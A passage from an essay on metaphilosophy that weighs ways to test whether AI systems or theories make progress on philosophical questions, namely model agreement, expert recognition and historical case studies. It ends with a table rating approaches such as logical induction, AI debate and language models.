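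The test's weakness is that forecasting what will settle a question means forecasting what people will accept. A historian who noticed that young philosophers tend to adopt the views of the most prestigious departments might predict the winners of many disputes without knowing whether the winners were right. Testing a theory on questions that later became scientific partly avoids this problem. Philosophers argued for over two thousand years about whether matter consists of atoms, and experiments eventually gave an answer that did not depend on prestige. A theory that could have identified this in 1800 as a question experiments could settle would have been right about something, but only about the kind of question that leaves philosophy.

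Leahy's demand for practical success, in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, has a similar limit, because someone who developed new forms of science very quickly, as he expected, could still be wrong about insects.

### Agreement between models and people

The commenter who asked how anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy had this test in mind, and hoped that better and better models would keep agreeing with one another and with people reasoning under protection. Models would count as agreeing if each gave an answer that the others considered acceptable and not disastrous, even if their answers differed. Suppose one model recommends banning a pesticide for the sake of insects, another recommends taxing it, and a third recommends ten years of research first. If all three can accept the research, people can go ahead with it while the models still disagree about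 insects. The commenter hoped this would produce something good fairly early, but called the optimism "not well justified and possibly motivated".

Dai objected that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had discovered yet. Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. When all five agree, they are right about 99.9% of the time. But if one question in ten belongs to a class that all five get wrong, they are right only about 75% of the time when they agree, and their answers don't show which questions belong to the class.

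The commenter and Dai also disagreed about the human side of the comparison. The commenter doubted that anyone could specify a process of human reasoning sure to reach the right outcome if it ran forever, and thought that one candidate, HCH, might have subtle faults. In HCH, a scheme proposed by Paul Christiano, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. Dai admitted that he had not worked out the details of his own alternative, a group of experts reasoning without time pressure, but he didn't think doing so would be hugely difficult.

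Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if they reasoned in different ways. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining very different plans for making AI good at philosophy and trusting the results where they converge. One could also combine the conclusions of several AIs that follow different rules of reasoning, so that no single set of rules decides everything. This reduces errors specific to one method, but not errors that come from human writings, which all the methods would probably draw on.

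Disagreement between the models would be just as hard to interpret. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. If so, competent models could disagree forever without any of them being faulty. Anyone who uses this test should therefore decide beforehand what to conclude if the models disagree, or if they agree with one another but not with the protected humans.

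### Whether informed people find the theory convincing

Turing's definition of computation passed this test when it convinced Gödel. One advocate of research on metaphilosophy hoped for a similar breakthrough, one that everyone could accept as correct after extensive review and then use to speed up the rest of philosophy. The advocate argued that this was more likely in metaphilosophy than in metaethics because people had put much more effort into metaethics, leaving fewer easy discoveries.

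People can also find a false theory convincing. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, asks what makes a conceptual clarification actually clarifying and not merely satisfying, and describes humans as poor judges of this in real time. Forecasting tools have less of this problem because events eventually show which forecasts were right. For forecasting, Forethought recommends models with strict historical cutoffs, which could answer old questions without knowing the outcomes.

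For conceptual research, Forethought offers no comparable measure. It recommends looking for training methods that people have some reason to believe lead towards the truth, such as having models compete with copies of themselves. It also recommends theoretical work on what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated in areas without clear answers. So the measures available in 2026, such as the Conceptual Reasoning Index, test how well models judge arguments, and none measures progress on a theory of philosophy.

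Philosophers might recognize good clarifications more reliably after a delay. Researchers could ask philosophers which of a hundred clarifications convinced them, then ask the same philosophers two years later which ones they still accept and have used in their own work. This would probably filter out some clarifications that are satisfying but empty, though it would not filter out those that appeal to a lasting prejudice.

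People might also reject a correct conclusion. A reader of an essay by Bentham's Bulldog predicted that a superintelligence would reject moral realism, and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog would still refuse to accept its conclusion. Someone would then have to decide whether the philosophers were being stubborn or had noticed a mistake. An explicit theory would make that easier to decide than the conclusion alone would, because the philosophers could point to the step they rejected.

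### Collecting cases in which confusion fell

The historical and predictive tests both need examples. One natural source is cases where confusion about a question fell sharply, such as Turing's work and Darwin's explanation of why living things seem designed. But someone who studies only famous successes can learn the wrong lesson.

Successes alone cannot show whether a method of philosophical reasoning helps. Suppose a historian finds that in 18 of 20 successes somebody first stated the question in a formal language, but that people had also formalised 180 of 200 questions that are still confusing. The success rate is 9% both for the 198 formalised questions, with 18 successes, and for the 22 others, with 2 successes, so formalising made no difference.

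To avoid this, the historian should choose the questions from a source written before anyone knew which ones would be answered. In 1880 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond listed seven "world riddles", including the origin of life, the apparent purposefulness of nature and free will. Biologists now explain apparent purpose by natural selection. They have not explained the origin of life, but they broadly agree about what kind of evidence would support an explanation. Philosophers still disagree about what would settle the question of free will. Seven questions are too few for statistics, so she might take a random sample from old encyclopaedias or from university examination papers of 1900.

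She also needs a sign that confusion has fallen. A good sign is that people who disagree about the answer agree about what would settle it. Readers could judge this from texts of different dates, preferably without being told what methods the writers had used. Agreement on the answer itself is a worse sign, because it would exclude the origin of life, which has no agreed answer, and because people can agree because of fashion. The historian would then compare what people did in the decades before confusion fell with what they did about questions for which it never fell. She should count separately the questions that people stopped asking. She should also check each success again thirty years later, because in the 1930s many philosophers thought logical positivism had disposed of metaphysics, and few think so now.

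### The tests applied

In the table, "partly" means that an approach passes largely because of its assumptions, or passes only for some questions. "Untested" means that someone could run the test but apparently nobody has.

| Approach | Formal | Historical | Predictive | Agreement | Recognition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a computation | No | Partly | No | Untested | Partly | It fits Turing's success in hindsight but leaves out the standard for choosing a computation. |
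| Logical induction | Yes | Untested | No | Partly | Partly | Its theorems are strong, but two logical inductors can differ permanently about statements that nobody can prove or refute. |
| Updateless decision theory | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Several people reached similar ideas independently, but it is a product of philosophy, not an account of how to do it, and informed critics reject it. |
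| Argumentation frameworks | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | People must supply the arguments and attacks, and different rules accept different arguments. |
| AI debate | Yes | Untested | Partly | Untested | Partly | The theorem shows which questions a perfect judge could settle, but many philosophical disputes end in a step that no judge can test. |
| Language models | No | Untested | No | Partly | No | They come close to expert ratings of objections, but they offer no explicit theory for anyone to examine. |

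Some of these verdicts are debatable. A defender of updateless decision theory could correctly say that it was never meant to describe philosophical reasoning. The table includes it because people sometimes cite it as the best example of progress. Debate gets a "partly" for prediction because the theory implies that debate should help most when the debaters can point to something the judge can check, and the experiments broadly fit that.

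The approaches that do best on the formal test all start from material that people have already made exact: a formal language, a list of attacks between arguments, or a judge who follows a fixed program. Language models can start from an ordinary question, but people have no theory of what the models do with it. A combination might therefore do better than any single approach. For instance, a model could propose arguments and an argumentation framework could work out which of them stand. Researchers could test this combination using a model trained only on old texts and count how often it finds an objection that philosophers raised later. That test would only cover advances that people have already recognised, so the combination could pass and still share every mistake that philosophers have not yet noticed.
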